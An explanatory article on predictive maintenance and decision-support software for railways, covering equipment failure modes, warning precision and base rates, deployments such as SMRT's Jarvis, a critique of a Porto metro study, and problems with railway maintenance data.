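# Predictive maintenance and decision-support AI on railways: how it can fail and what human oversight can do

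## What do predictive maintenance and decision-support systems do on a railway?

In predictive maintenance, engineers use data about a component's condition to forecast when it will fail, and they time maintenance by that forecast. A decision-support system is software that recommends an action to a person who remains responsible for taking it. Railways use both. A maintenance team may receive a list of the motors most likely to jam this month, and a dispatcher, the person who directs train movements, may receive a suggestion to hold one train so that another can pass. Some of this software uses machine learning, in which a program fits its own rules to past data. Much railway monitoring is simpler and compares a measurement with a limit that an engineer chose.

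*Digitalised Predictive Maintenance in Railways* (2026), a University of Birmingham review of 73 papers, traces the commercial case for predictive maintenance to rising demand. Railways run faster trains with heavier axle loads, so the track wears out sooner. Repairing things after they break disrupts the service, while servicing everything on a fixed calendar wastes healthy parts. The review cites research in which forecasting cut the number of maintenance jobs by up to 48% compared with a schedule. This best-case figure doesn't measure how many failures the forecasts caught.

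### The equipment and how it fails

A steel rail on a busy line carries thousands of wheels a day. Cracks start at or just below the surface and grow a little with each load. If a crack grows right through, the rail breaks, and a train can derail at the gap.

Where tracks diverge, a point machine (a switch machine in North America) moves the switch rails from one position to the other. The machinery also locks the rails and confirms their position to the signalling system. If the motor jams or a stone stops the switch rail from closing, the signalling system receives no confirmation, so the signal stays red and trains queue. A switch that is slightly open while the equipment shows it closed is a much rarer and much worse failure.

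A track circuit shows whether a train occupies a section of track. Current flows through the two rails to a relay at the far end. When a train enters the section, its axles connect the rails and divert the current, so the relay drops and the section shows as occupied. The circuit is designed so that most faults have the same effect. A cut wire, for example, also stops current from reaching the relay, so trains stop even though the section is empty. Rust or crushed leaves on the rail can cause the opposite and dangerous fault, in which the circuit fails to detect a train.

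Axle bearings sit at the ends of each axle and let it turn under the weight of the vehicle. A bearing runs hot if it has lost its grease or its rollers have begun to flake. If it stays in service, it may seize, and the heat can weaken the end of the axle until it breaks off and the vehicle derails. Many railways therefore place sensors called hot-bearing detectors beside the track to measure the temperature of each bearing as the train passes. A detector can stop a healthy train by reading too high, or give no sign of an overheating bearing by reading too low. Even a perfect detector cannot catch a bearing that overheats between it and the next detector.

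### Four ways to time a repair

The usual vocabulary comes from EN 13306, the European standard for maintenance terms. *A Survey of AI-Enabled Predictive Maintenance for Railway Infrastructure* (Bris-Peñalver, Verdecia-Peña and Alonso, 2026) applies it to railways. It covers 63 studies of fixed equipment and leaves out vehicles, but the categories apply equally well to vehicle parts such as axle bearings.

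Under corrective maintenance, a railway runs a part until it fails and then replaces it. This is sensible for a waiting-room lamp but very hard to justify as a policy for bearings, because a bearing failure can cause a derailment. Every railway still needs a procedure for bearings that fail despite other maintenance.

Under scheduled maintenance (called "predetermined" in the standard), the wheels and axle go to a workshop after a fixed mileage or number of years, and staff overhaul the bearing whatever its condition. Many bearings still have years of life left at that point, but one with a badly fitted seal may fail long before its scheduled overhaul.

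In condition-based maintenance, staff monitor a bearing's temperature or vibration and remove the bearing when a reading passes a limit, rather than on a fixed date. EN 13306 classes both this and fixed-schedule maintenance as preventive. The railway discards fewer sound bearings, but the warning may come late. By the time a bearing is hot enough to set off a trackside alarm, the crew may have to stop the train wherever it is.

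Predictive maintenance uses the same sort of measurements to estimate what happens next. A model might take several weeks of readings from one bearing, along with the train's load and speed at each pass, and estimate the chance that the bearing will overheat within a month. A planner can then book the vehicle into a depot. This gives the railway days or weeks to respond instead of minutes, but with more uncertainty, because somebody has to act on a bearing that is not yet hot and might never overheat.

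Bris-Peñalver and colleagues add a further stage, prescriptive maintenance, in which the software also proposes what to do and when. This turns predictive maintenance into decision support, because the engineer gets both a warning that a bearing is likely to fail and a recommendation to replace it on Thursday night. They describe prescriptive maintenance as still emerging and write that most ordinary practice remains reactive or depends on limited rule-based diagnostics.

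No railway uses one maintenance regime for everything. More preventive work costs more but saves money on breakdowns, so the total cost is lowest at some intermediate amount, and managers try to stay near it. Adif, which runs Spain's rail infrastructure, approves its general criteria for preventive maintenance every year for each technical area. Its signalling engineers have good reason to keep doing some work on a fixed schedule. Bris-Peñalver and colleagues give the example of staff who inspect and clean track circuits every six or twelve months, whatever their condition.

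### Fixed limits and learned models

The word "AI" obscures a distinction that is important for judging the evidence. Suppose a railway sets its hot-bearing alarm at 90°C above the air temperature. One bearing passes the detector at 50°C above, up from 35°C a week ago, while every other bearing on the train is at about 20°C above. A fixed threshold triggers no alarm, since 50 is less than 90.

An engineer who dislikes that result can write a better rule, such as an alarm whenever a bearing runs 25 degrees hotter than its neighbours. The new rule would catch this bearing, but it is still a fixed threshold that a person chose and can explain.

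To build a learned model, engineers collect the records of many bearings, mark the ones that later failed, and run a procedure that adjusts the weight of each input (such as temperature, trend or load) until the model's outputs match the known outcomes as closely as possible. The model may pick up combinations of inputs that no engineer would have thought to write down. It may also pick up coincidences in the records, and with complex models it can be hard to tell which it has found. The output is usually a score, such as a 7% chance of failure within thirty days. The railway must still choose a threshold for sending someone to look, but it applies to the score rather than the temperature. How often the resulting warnings prove right depends heavily on how rare the failure is.

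An accident in which a fixed-limit detector gave no alarm is evidence about that limit, the spacing of the detectors and the people who handle alarms. It is only indirect evidence about learned models, which might have detected the failing bearing or might have had faults of their own.

### Dispatchers, advice and the interlocking

Planners write the timetable, often many months ahead. On the day, dispatchers direct the trains and resolve conflicts between them. In Britain, signallers and controllers share this work. Signallers set the routes, and controllers decide what to do about late trains, missing crews and broken-down rolling stock.

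Dispatchers commonly use a graph that shows each train as a line, with time on one axis and distance on the other. Where two lines cross on a single track, two trains would be in the same place at the same time. Decision-support software projects the lines forward from the trains' current positions, marks the conflicts and proposes a remedy, such as holding a freight train in a loop for six minutes. The dispatcher can accept, change or ignore the proposal. In some installations, the software also requests the route automatically unless someone intervenes. Vendors are keen on this kind of automation. Huawei's *AI Keeps Railway Moving* (2025), an announcement of train-scheduling software, promises "closed-loop management" from sensing to decision-making, a phrase that leaves unclear how much the dispatcher still decides.

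Every request from the dispatcher or the software has to pass through the interlocking, the safety equipment that prevents conflicting routes. Before a signal clears, the interlocking checks that no conflicting route is set, that the switches lie correctly and are locked, and, on most modern lines, that the track ahead is clear. If a scheduling program recommends sending two trains towards each other, the interlocking rejects the second request. Bad advice usually causes delay, for example by sending a train to the wrong platform or leaving an express stuck behind a slow goods train for forty kilometres.

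An interlocking protects trains only if its inputs are correct, so a train that a track circuit has missed is still a hazard. It also receives no information about cracked rails or, in general, about workers on the line. When signalling equipment breaks down, staff may verbally authorise drivers to pass red signals. An error on the dispatcher's screen can then cause harm that the interlocking would otherwise have prevented. Some lightly used lines, particularly in North America, have no signals and routinely rely on the dispatcher's instructions.

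Even so, maintenance is very different. If a model passes a cracked rail as sound and no inspector looks again, the next train runs over the crack. A track circuit may detect a clean break, because the gap interrupts the current, but not a crack that hasn't gone all the way through. A train with a failing bearing may or may not pass another detector further along the line. A missed failure in a rail or bearing can therefore kill people, whereas one in a point machine mostly causes delays, because the interlocking normally prevents anything worse. The risk from a predictive system's missed failures therefore depends on which component it monitors.

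### What railways had in service by 2026

Railway adoption of predictive maintenance was "still in its infancy" at the end of 2024, according to *Towards Smart Maintenance*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology (Foeken, 2024). Japan, France and Germany had programmes, but these were largely pilots or early deployments and mostly for passenger trains. The announcements of 2026 are more ambitious, but they need careful reading because nearly all the information comes from the companies and authorities responsible for the systems.

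SMRT, the dominant rail operator in Singapore, presented its Jarvis platform on 14 April 2026 at an event held by the software company Oracle. STRIDES Technologies, SMRT's engineering arm, developed it on an Oracle database. According to GovInsider's *Meet JARVIS*, the platform has been combining data from separate systems since January 2026. Jarvis has two parts. Machine-learning models look for early signs of faults in sensor readings and maintenance data. A chatbot on top of them, built on large language models (the kind of software behind ChatGPT), lets engineers question the company's records in ordinary language. According to Computer Weekly's *SMRT taps AI and analytics to predict rail faults and speed up maintenance*, those records cover more than 30 years of operating, engineering and failure data, previously scattered across text, graphs and flowcharts.

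Jarvis has an obvious appeal for SMRT, whose engineers have about three hours a night to reach the track. Ngien Hoon Ping, the company's chief executive, told Computer Weekly that when a fault keeps recurring, Jarvis lets technicians find out exactly which point machine is responsible and go straight to it. That sounds useful, but it is diagnosis rather than prediction, because the faults have already been occurring. Point machine failures mostly cause delay, so the example suits the target that Computer Weekly mentions, an average of one million train-kilometres between failures. That target measures reliability and gives little indication of rare, dangerous defects.

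Nobody outside the project can yet tell how well the predictive part works. STRIDES's *Case Study* claims earlier identification of failure risks and faster decisions but gives no figures for either. It also claims that all of the platform's insights are transparent, that engineers remain accountable and that Jarvis is "proven in live service". The last claim is hard to reconcile with the other accounts. Oracle (2026) calls Jarvis a pilot project, and Chng (2026), in *In Singapore, SMRT applies AI on decades of data for predictive train maintenance*, describes it as in its early stages. SMRT appears to have a working pilot on a live railway but no published results yet.

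China has far larger numbers for a different task, watching the track rather than forecasting equipment failure. At a press conference on 20 August 2026, Liu Yan, an official of the National Railway Administration, the country's rail regulator, described a system that combines video and radar to detect people and objects on high-speed lines. The system uses 56,000 cameras, and staff had dealt with nearly 310,000 valid alarms by April 2026, according to 安 (2026), *人工智能+铁路应用场景，国家铁路局有新动作*, in the business outlet Yicai. The alarm figure leaves out false alarms. Without a count of those, or of the intrusions that the cameras missed, it shows only that people use the system a lot.

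Trackside cameras in China photograph passing trains so that software can pick out possible faults in key components. Zhao Hongwei of the China Academy of Railway Sciences described them in a March 2026 interview, first published by Luo (2026) in *AI set to transform high-speed rail, adviser says*. Ngày Nay's *AI cách mạng hóa đường sắt cao tốc*, a Vietnamese account of the interview, adds that a large model built for railways is in pilot use. The sources describe models that forecast failures mainly as an aim. The Chinese regulator's technology plan, which IT之家's *国家铁路局发布《铁路科技创新“十五五”规划》* dates to 12 October 2026, calls for rail-specific models built on operating and maintenance data. The plan's targets for 2030 are at least 20 high-quality datasets and at least 20 typical uses of AI, according to 张 (2026) in *“十五五”交通基础设施加速向“绿”向“智”*. Britain is also at the planning stage. In April, Network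 Rail's *Railway sets course for AI on journey to Great British Railways* (2026) announced the sector's first joint AI action plan, whose hoped-for benefits include earlier fault detection.

### Where such systems can go wrong

The hot bearing example shows most of the ways these systems fail. The data may be wrong because a sensor reads low or a workshop logged a replacement against the wrong axle. Correct data may also be a poor guide if the railway has since bought a new type of bearing or begun to run heavier trains in hotter summers. The threshold may be so high that the alarm comes too late, or so low that crews stop healthy trains every week. A program that optimises train or repair schedules can produce a plan that fits its inputs but not the real situation, if those inputs are wrong about where the trains are or what the work involves. Failures can also come from how people use the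 system. Even if the model flags the right bearing in good time, an engineer who has met forty false alarms that month may leave it for later, and a dispatcher may take a screen without warnings as proof that nothing is wrong.

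## How does a model turn sensor readings into a warning, and how often is the warning right?

An electric point machine draws power each time it moves the switch rails. A plot of that power over time, called a trace, covers a few seconds. A healthy trace has a peak as the rails start to move, a flatter stretch while they slide across, and another peak when they reach the other side. In *Scalable, Technology-Agnostic Diagnosis and Predictive Maintenance for Point Machine using Deep Learning* (2025), Ci, Di Santi and colleagues, who all work for the train and signalling manufacturer Alstom, found this pattern in three types of machine.

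Faults distort the trace. If the plates under the switch rails are dry, the motor works harder and the flat part of the trace is higher. A stone in the gap adds a surge as the motor pushes against it. Supplier MPEC's web page *points remote condition monitoring* shows a saw-toothed trace that typically comes from worn motor brushes. A visual inspection might miss this fault.

### From the trace to a work order

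The raw trace needs cleaning before a model can use it. Electrical noise blurs the trace, and two healthy machines can draw quite different amounts of power because of where and how they are installed. Ci and colleagues use a proprietary cleaning step that brings traces to a common shape, so a model can compare a machine in a tunnel with one in a laboratory.

Engineers can then describe the trace with a few numbers, called features, such as the height of the first peak or the length of the movement. The traces in *Performance Degradation Assessment for Electrical Machines Based on SOM and Hybrid DHMM* (2018), from a Chinese railway station, have at least 165 data points each, which was too many for the method to handle directly. In *Degradation Detection Method for Railway Point Machines* (2018), one program groups similar sets of features into stages of wear, and another learns to assign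 each new trace to a stage.

A neural network can learn its own features from the cleaned curve, so engineers don't have to design new ones for every type of machine. Ci and colleagues trained a network on movements of a test-bench machine, where they knew the fault behind each trace.

Whichever method a railway picks, the output is a score. Suppose the flat stretch of one machine's trace has been rising for two weeks. The score for friction goes from 1% to 7%, and because this is above the threshold of 5%, the software issues a warning. A maintenance controller notices that the same machine has set off eleven warnings since morning and combines them into one work order to clean and grease the plates on Tuesday night. The technician writes down what she finds, and her note may later become training data.

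These last steps are routine administration, but they matter as much as the model, and they also apply to monitoring with fixed limits. Network Rail's *Intelligent Infrastructure Remote Condition Monitoring Process* (2010) sets out controls for monitoring equipment, and the accompanying manual has separate sections on calibrating alarm levels and managing the resulting alarms.

### Anomalies, fault types and remaining life

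An anomaly detector needs only examples of normal operation. Engineers might train a network to reproduce healthy traces and treat any trace that it reproduces badly as suspect. This measures how unusual the movement was but doesn't identify the cause, which may just be cold weather. Bouketta, Niar and Ouarnoughi (2026) reviewed 68 studies in *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* and concluded that such methods can detect previously unrecorded faults but give more false alarms in noisy conditions.

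A fault classifier names the fault, such as "friction" or "obstacle", which is much more useful to a technician deciding what to bring to the repair. But it needs labelled examples of every fault it is supposed to recognise. The test-bench data for one of Alstom's machine types, the MJ, contain no examples of misaligned parts. A classifier trained on those data would have to report a misaligned MJ machine as healthy or as having a different fault.

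Labelling takes a lot of work because a specialist has to go through the sensor data and decide what was wrong at each moment. In *A Survey on Data-Driven Predictive Maintenance for the Railway Industry*, Davari, Veloso and colleagues (2021) thought this made learning from labelled data unfeasible for live industrial sensor streams. A test bench avoids this problem, provided that laboratory faults resemble real ones.

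Estimating how long a part will last is harder still. The model might estimate that a motor needs replacing in forty days, and a useful estimate also gives a range. To do this, the model needs histories of similar parts from early wear to failure, which are scarce because railways try to replace worn parts before they fail. Some failures, such as those caused by a stone, happen suddenly, so there is no remaining life to estimate.

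Besides naming a fault or predicting the date of a failure, a model can forecast whether the machine will fail within a fixed period, such as a week. This simpler forecast is the easiest kind of warning to check.

### How often the warning is right

Three measures describe how well such a warning system performs. Sensitivity (also called recall) is the share of failing machines that get a warning. Specificity is the share of healthy machines that don't get one. Precision is the share of warnings that are right. Technicians experience precision directly, because it determines how often they find a fault when they respond to a warning.

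If a network has 10,000 point machines and 10 of them will fail this week, a model with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99% would give a warning for 9 of the 10. It would also give a warning for 1% of the 9,990 healthy machines, or about 100. Only 9 of the roughly 109 warnings, about 8%, would be right.

The trouble comes from the base rate, which here is one failure per thousand machines. Healthy machines are so numerous that even a small error rate among them swamps the real failures. The general formula, with *b* for the base rate, is

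precision = (sensitivity × *b*) / (sensitivity × *b* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *b*)).

Raising the specificity to 99.9% changes the picture:

| | Specificity 99% | Specificity 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Failing machines with a warning | 9 | 9 |
| Failing machines with no warning | 1 | 1 |
| Healthy machines with a warning | about 100 | about 10 |
| Share of warnings that are right | 8% | 47% |

Even with perfect sensitivity, catching all 10 failures at 99% specificity would raise precision only to 9%. This arithmetic doesn't depend on machine learning, so a fixed limit on motor power with the same error rates would give the same result.

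The result depends on what one counts. The example gives each machine one verdict a week, but real systems score every movement. In a metro that Ci and colleagues monitored, each machine moved about 17 times a day. At that rate, 10,000 machines would make about 1.2 million movements a week, and a specificity of 99% per movement would mean around 12,000 false alarms. Alstom's team claim a false-alarm rate below 0.01% of movements, which would mean fewer than about 120 a week on the imaginary network.

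Precision can also be much higher on research data than in service when faults are more common in the data than on the network. The Chinese station study used 2,080 samples, of which 180 (about 9%) were faults. With that share of faults, about 90% of the warnings from the model in the example would be right. On a network where one machine in a thousand is about to fail, 8% of the same model's warnings would be right.

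Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is misleading here. A program that never issues a warning is correct for 9,990 of 10,000 machines, an accuracy of 99.9%. The model that catches 9 failures out of 10 scores 99.0%, so anyone choosing by accuracy would pick the program that never warns. Yet Bouketta and colleagues found that accuracy was the most common measure in the research, reported by 42 of their 68 studies. Only 5 reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how precision changes as the threshold is lowered to catch more failures.

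### When a warning is worth acting on

A warning that is wrong eleven times in twelve sounds like one to ignore. Whether it is depends on the costs. Suppose an inspection costs *C* and, if the machine was going to fail, averts a loss of *L*. Write *p* for the probability of failure. Inspecting costs *C* for certain, and leaving the machine alone costs *pL* on average, so inspection is the cheaper choice when *pL* > *C*, or

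*p* > *C* / *L*.

If an inspection costs €500 and averts a loss of €50,000, the threshold is 1%. The warnings in the example are right 8% of the time, which is well above it. Following up all 109 warnings costs about €54,500 and averts €450,000 of losses. Inspecting every machine on the network would cost €5 million and avert €500,000 of losses.

At these prices, catching one failure saves as much as 100 inspections cost. A railway that raises its threshold to avoid 90 false alarms a week saves €45,000 in inspections, but loses money overall if it misses even one more failure that week.

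In this rule, *L* is the loss that the inspection averts, which is smaller than the cost of the failure if technicians sometimes miss the fault. If they find four out of five faults, the threshold rises to 1.25%. The score must also be a true probability, meaning that about 7 in 100 machines with a score of 7% fail. A model trained on data in which faults are overrepresented will give scores that are far too high unless engineers correct them. The rule assumes, too, that there are enough technicians to visit every flagged machine. If the night shift can only reach 20 machines, visiting one means not visiting another. Staff who meet false alarms every night may also eventually stop believing the true ones.

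Bouketta and colleagues found that only 2 of the 68 studies evaluated their models by cost. In their example, an unnecessary inspection costs a few hundred euros and a missed brake fault costs €100,000 or more, which would put the threshold for a warning at a fault probability of a few tenths of one per cent.

Brakes raise the question of how to account for safety. Delay is comparatively easy to price, and the manual that accompanies Network Rail's standard mentions that preventing failures avoids financial penalties for train delays. A derailment is much harder to price, mainly because in practice nobody knows its probability well enough. Transport economists do put a money value on preventing a death, though many people object to that.

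Suppose a derailment costs €50 million. If one failure in 10,000 leads to a derailment, this adds €5,000 to the average loss per failure, and the threshold falls only from 1% to 0.9%. If one failure in 100 does, it adds €500,000 and the threshold falls to 0.09%. These thresholds lead to very different maintenance policies, and for an event that happens once in several decades, there are too few cases on record to tell which is right. Safety is also a reason to inspect less, because inspections put people on the track.

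A railway can avoid the calculation by setting a maximum rate of missed failures and then minimising false alarms within that limit. This is probably the more honest approach for bearings and rails, where a missed failure can kill. It still puts a value on safety, because someone has decided how many extra inspections each additional catch is worth. For point machines, where the interlocking turns most failures into delays, the simple rule works tolerably well.

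### How much notice the warning gives

A correct warning that arrives ten minutes before a failure is too late for scheduling a repair. Maintenance engineers refer to the interval between the first detectable sign of a fault and the failure itself, which Davari and colleagues describe as the time in which the repair has to happen. This interval may be weeks for a dry slide plate, but it is close to zero for a stone caught in the switch.

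The useful notice is shorter than this interval because the warning comes only when the score crosses the threshold. Lowering the threshold gives earlier warnings but more false alarms. A sensitivity figure therefore means little without a stated minimum warning time. A system might catch 90% of failures an hour ahead but only 30% a week ahead, and a railway that needs a week to get a crew onto the track should judge it only by the 30% figure.

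Veloso, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) report in *The MetroPT dataset for predictive maintenance* that the metro operator in Porto, Portugal, needs at least two hours' notice to take a train out of service safely.

### The Porto metro study

The Porto data come from the air production unit on the roof of one train. The unit supplies compressed air to systems including the brakes and suspension. It has no backup, so the train has to be taken out of service when it fails. According to Veloso and colleagues, fixed limits don't usually detect these failures in advance, which makes the unit a good candidate for a learned model. Sixteen sensor signals, recorded every second from January to June 2022, produced almost 11 million records. The unit failed three times in that period, with two air leaks and one oil leak.

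*An Explainable Machine Learning Framework for Railway Predictive Maintenance using Data Streams* (García-Méndez, de Arriba-Pérez and colleagues, 2025) used these data to test a model that learns continuously. For each signal, the software calculates averages, spreads and frequencies over recent periods of 2 to 23 minutes. These go into an adaptive random forest, a set of 50 decision trees that vote on whether the unit is healthy or has one of the three faults. The software also writes a short explanation of each classification, naming the sensors with abnormal readings.

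García-Méndez and colleagues kept only the data from the day before each failure to the day after it, and marked the two hours before each failure as part of the failure. They then used roughly one record in fifty, or about 12,000. The model predicted the state of the unit at each record, then was updated with the correct answer before the next one. Its accuracy was 99.62%, and its average F-measure, which combines precision and sensitivity for each class, was 98.90%. The researchers conclude that the method can anticipate critical events while minimizing both false alarms and missed failures.

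The scores don't support that conclusion, partly because the selection left out about 94% of the recording, nearly all of it ordinary running, where most false alarms would occur. Records marked as failures make up 39% of what remained. More than 90% of those come from after the failure began, when the task is to detect a leak rather than predict one.

The model must have classified most of the records from the two hours before each failure correctly, since it made only about 46 errors in total. But the test gave it labels that depended on later events. A record from 20:00 on 28 February counts as a failure only because a pipe burst at 21:53. Nobody could have known that at 20:00, yet the model received the label straight after its guess, since the researchers describe no delay. Each type of fault also occurred only once, so the model had no example of an oil leak until the test supplied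 one, two hours before the leak began.

As a very crude comparison, a program that ignored the sensors and repeated the correct answer for the previous record would be more accurate than the model. With the records in time order, it would be wrong only at the six points where the state changes, at the start and end of each failure, so its accuracy would be about 99.95%.

Even a flawless test on the Porto data would have rested on only three failures. A method that catches 37% of failures would still catch all three about one time in twenty. Veloso and colleagues suggest scoring by failure rather than by record, so that a forecast counts as correct if it overlaps with a real failure. Scoring this way makes it obvious how little three failures can prove. The two papers also disagree about which air leak was which.

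García-Méndez and colleagues also compare their result with an F-measure of 33.6% for a neural network published in 2021, but a paper from 2021 can't have used data recorded in 2022. Their study does show that the sensor readings during each fault differ enough from normal ones for a model to tell them apart once it has examples. It also shows that the software can process 58 records a second, while the train produces only one a second. The study doesn't establish whether the software would have given two hours' notice of a fourth failure.

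### Results from working railways

The Alstom study offers better evidence because it includes machines in passenger service. The researchers trained a model on one MJ machine in the laboratory, then applied it to 28 machines on a metro for 121 days. It marked 178 of 58,407 movements as showing an obstacle or friction, and experts confirmed that all 178 were real anomalies. On a second railway, with 17 machines of another type, it marked 21 of 13,119 movements, and an expert confirmed those too.

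This is an impressive record, particularly for a model that moved from a test bench to a working railway, but it doesn't establish the precision above 99.99% that Ci and colleagues claim. That would take about 30,000 correct warnings in a row. After a run of 178, up to about 1.7% of warnings could still be false, and more if many of the 178 came from the same few machines. Ci and colleagues also don't explain how the experts checked the warnings. If the experts only looked at the same trace as the model, they could confirm that it was abnormal, but not that the machine was going to fail.

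The larger gap in the evidence concerns missed failures. The researchers report missing 0.12% of faults on the test bench, but write that they cannot know which anomalies the model failed to detect on railways in service. That is fair for slight distortions of the trace, but a metro's operators know when a point machine has stopped working, because trains are delayed. They could check how many of these failures had a warning beforehand, and how early it came.

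An infrastructure manager is well placed to measure how accurate the warnings are, since it holds both the warnings and the failure records. For the same machines over the same period, it would need to count the warnings issued, the warnings after which technicians found a defect, and the failures that came without a warning. A brief search found no infrastructure manager that has published all three figures.

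## What is wrong with the data that railways have?

To count its warnings, defects and missed failures, a railway would have to rely on records that its staff and equipment made for other purposes. Many faults in those records are mundane, such as wrong dates. The most awkward one is that the records don't show when most parts would have failed, because good maintenance removes them first.

### Parts that never get to fail

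Railways have few failure histories because they replace parts that still work. If a workshop replaces an axle bearing at 500,000 km, nobody can know whether it would have failed at 510,000 km or run to a million. Statisticians call this a censored lifetime, because the record gives only a minimum life. *Digitalised Predictive Maintenance in Railways* calls the shortage of failure histories a "safety paradox". One dataset on rail fasteners had over 6,000 healthy cases and 47 with a missing clamp.

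There are two tempting shortcuts with censored records, and both give wrong answers. Take an imaginary batch of 100 bearings, some of which the workshop replaced early because it was changing the wheels anyway:

| Distance | Bearings in service | Failed | Replaced while still working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 km | 100 | 5 | 0 |
| 300,000 km | 95 | 0 | 55 |
| 400,000 km | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| 500,000 km | 30 | 0 | 30 |

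An analyst who treats every replaced bearing as healthy will underestimate the chance that a bearing fails before 500,000 km. With 15 failures among 100 bearings, the analyst's estimate is 15%, but 55 of the bearings had left service before the distance at which most of the failures happened. A model learns the same error if its training labels say that those 55 bearings survived to 500,000 km, which is only a guess.

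If an analyst leaves out the bearings that were replaced before they failed, the remaining 15 all failed, with an average life of about 333,000 km. That average is too low, and *Data Driven Block Replacement Scheduling* (2026) explains why this bias occurs for machines in general. The machines that last longest are the most likely to reach a planned replacement, so the lifetimes that end in failure are mostly short. A policy based only on those lifetimes can replace machines too often.

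Survival analysis uses both kinds of record. As *SurvCF(t)* (2026) sets out, each part gets a time and a flag, which is 1 for a failure and 0 for a censored lifetime. A bearing replaced at 500,000 km goes in as (500,000, 0). The Kaplan-Meier estimator, a standard method, then calculates the share of bearings still in service that survived each distance at which failures occurred. Here 95 of 100 survived 200,000 km and 30 of 40 survived 400,000 km. Multiplying the shares gives 0.95 × 0.75, or about 0.71, so the risk of failure before 500,000 km is about 29%, nearly twice the first analyst's answer.

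More elaborate survival models also take sensor readings as inputs, and *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (2023) notes that they can treat an early replacement differently from a breakdown. It is less clear how much they improve forecasts in practice. *RULSurv* (2024), a study of ball bearings, reported that no known earlier work had directly compared methods that account for censoring with methods that ignore it.

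The Kaplan-Meier estimate cannot cover bearing life beyond 500,000 km, where there are no bearings left. It also assumes that the early replacements were unrelated to the bearings' condition. If the workshop had removed those 55 because they were noisy, the 40 left behind would have been healthier, and even 29% would be too low. A workshop can recover some of the missing information by taking removed bearings apart and recording how worn they were.

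### Fault labels taken from work orders

Engineers often get their examples of failure from work orders, which are used to send out technicians, order parts and charge the right budget. None of this requires anyone to know when the fault began. Suppose a point machine jams early on Tuesday, and a technician fixes it by nine but doesn't close the order until Wednesday night. A program that takes the closing date as the failure date will treat a day of traces from the repaired machine as the run-up to the failure, and Monday's rising friction as normal.

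*Cleaning historical maintenance work order data for reliability analysis* examined records for heavy mobile equipment, not trains, and found that the location, type of failure and maintenance action were frequently missing or incorrect. Railway data need similar repairs. In *A fault detection method for railway point systems*, Vileiniskis, Remenyte-Prescott and Rama (2016) used expert knowledge to remove deficiencies in the labels before using field data on developing faults. Fault reports are still used as labels, for example in *Multimodal Data Analysis for Railway Switch Monitoring* (2026), which describes a method that learns from them to predict the remaining life of point machines.

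When failures are rare, even a low rate of labelling errors can make a large share of the recorded failures false. In the earlier example, 10 of 10,000 point machines fail in a week. If staff enter wrong location codes that record a failure against 0.1% of the healthy machines, this creates about 10 false failures, so about half of the failures in the training data are false.

A technician may record "no fault found" even when the warning was correct, because the fault can clear before she arrives. If a stone blocks the switch rail and a passing train shakes it loose, she finds a machine that works and makes the same entry she would make after a false alarm. If this happened with 3 of the 9 correct warnings in the example, the railway would calculate the model's precision as 6 out of 109, or 5.5%, instead of 8%. Retraining the model on those records would also teach it to classify three real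 obstructions as healthy movements.

A railway can do a lot about this with fairly little effort. It can take the time of failure from the signalling log, which records when the machine stopped confirming its position, and give technicians a short list of causes to choose from. "No fault found" should be a separate category, and engineers should leave those cases out of training unless other evidence shows whether there was a fault. Labelling old data by hand is much slower. *Digitalised Predictive Maintenance in Railways* cites a track maintenance project whose staff could label only about 10% of the data for each region.

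In *Railway Point-Operating Machine Fault Detection Using Unlabeled Signaling Sensor Data*, Mistry, Lane and Allen describe a method that uses no labels. They developed it on Network Rail data, and it adapts to the normal current of each point machine to pick out potential faults. The detector can therefore be built without relying on bad work orders, but checking how many of the potential faults are real still requires reliable labels.

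### Sensors that drift, drop out or lose the train

A hot-bearing detector with an increasingly dirty lens might read one degree lower every week. After 26 weeks, a bearing that is 95°C above the air temperature would read only 69°C above it, and an alarm with a fixed limit of 90°C would not sound. A learned model may also misinterpret the slow fall as an improvement in the bearings. Because drift affects the readings for every train, not just one with a failing bearing, engineers can detect it by comparing a detector's average reading with that of the next detector on the line, and recalibrate when the gap between them grows.

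Fixed limits cause a similar problem in track inspection. In *False alarm reduction in railway track quality inspections using machine learning*, Namoano, Starr and colleagues say that railways currently compare laser and camera measurements with simple thresholds and trigger maintenance automatically when a reading is over the threshold. Measurement error or a failed sensor can therefore send a crew to track that has no fault. The researchers also identify imprecise location data as a problem. If positions are accurate only to twenty metres, engineers can't be sure that dips measured in March and September are the same one, so they can't tell how fast it is growing.

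Bouketta and colleagues report that wireless sensor streams frequently have missing or corrupted segments, and that engineers commonly fill these gaps by interpolation, which estimates the missing values from those on either side. A straight line from the 14:00 reading to the 14:10 reading leaves out any spike at 14:05. The gap may itself be a symptom of a fault, because one loose connection can disturb both a motor and its sensor. It is safer to mark which values are estimates and give the model those marks as an input. In a system with fixed limits, the designers need to treat a missing reading as a fault, because otherwise missing data will look like normal operation.

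A trackside reading is also of little use without the identity of the train. A later section describes a case in Singapore where a monitoring system failed to record it. If a depot moves a wheelset to another coach without updating the register, the old coach's history continues with readings from the wrong bearings. Serial numbers on the wheelsets and a check of the axle count against the planned train catch many of these errors.

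### Records in separate systems

Bris-Peñalver and colleagues describe asset information scattered across the databases of different departments, with much of the most detailed inspection data on paper forms. JR East, a large Japanese operator, had independent systems for each division and no common data strategy. Asset names are also often inconsistent. One database might list a point machine as "104B" and another by its serial number, so a program that joins the databases has to match both entries to the same machine.

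Wrong clocks cause subtler errors. If a sensor's clock is an hour slow because nobody changed it for summer time, readings taken half an hour after a failure will be stamped half an hour before it. A model trained on these readings will appear to predict failures that have already happened. The Porto metro needs two hours' notice to withdraw a train, so an hour's error would be half of its warning period.

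Long and detailed records can still be incomplete. *Graph-Based Inference and Topology-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Railway Network Management* (2026) used ten years of Swiss Federal Railways data on track around Zurich, including measurements taken roughly every six months and a maintenance log. The paper warns of potential logging errors. If a crew repairs a section between two measurements and nobody logs the work, the track appears to have improved without maintenance.

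Millitarì, Ferrari and Spagnolo studied the traction system of one type of train run by Trenord, which operates regional services mostly in Lombardy. They had to join separate files for scheduled maintenance, corrective maintenance and train journeys with 1,892,948 diagnostic events from the trains' control units. These events included losses of power, missing motor-speed signals and water temperatures above a fixed threshold, so simple rules on the train produced much of the raw data.

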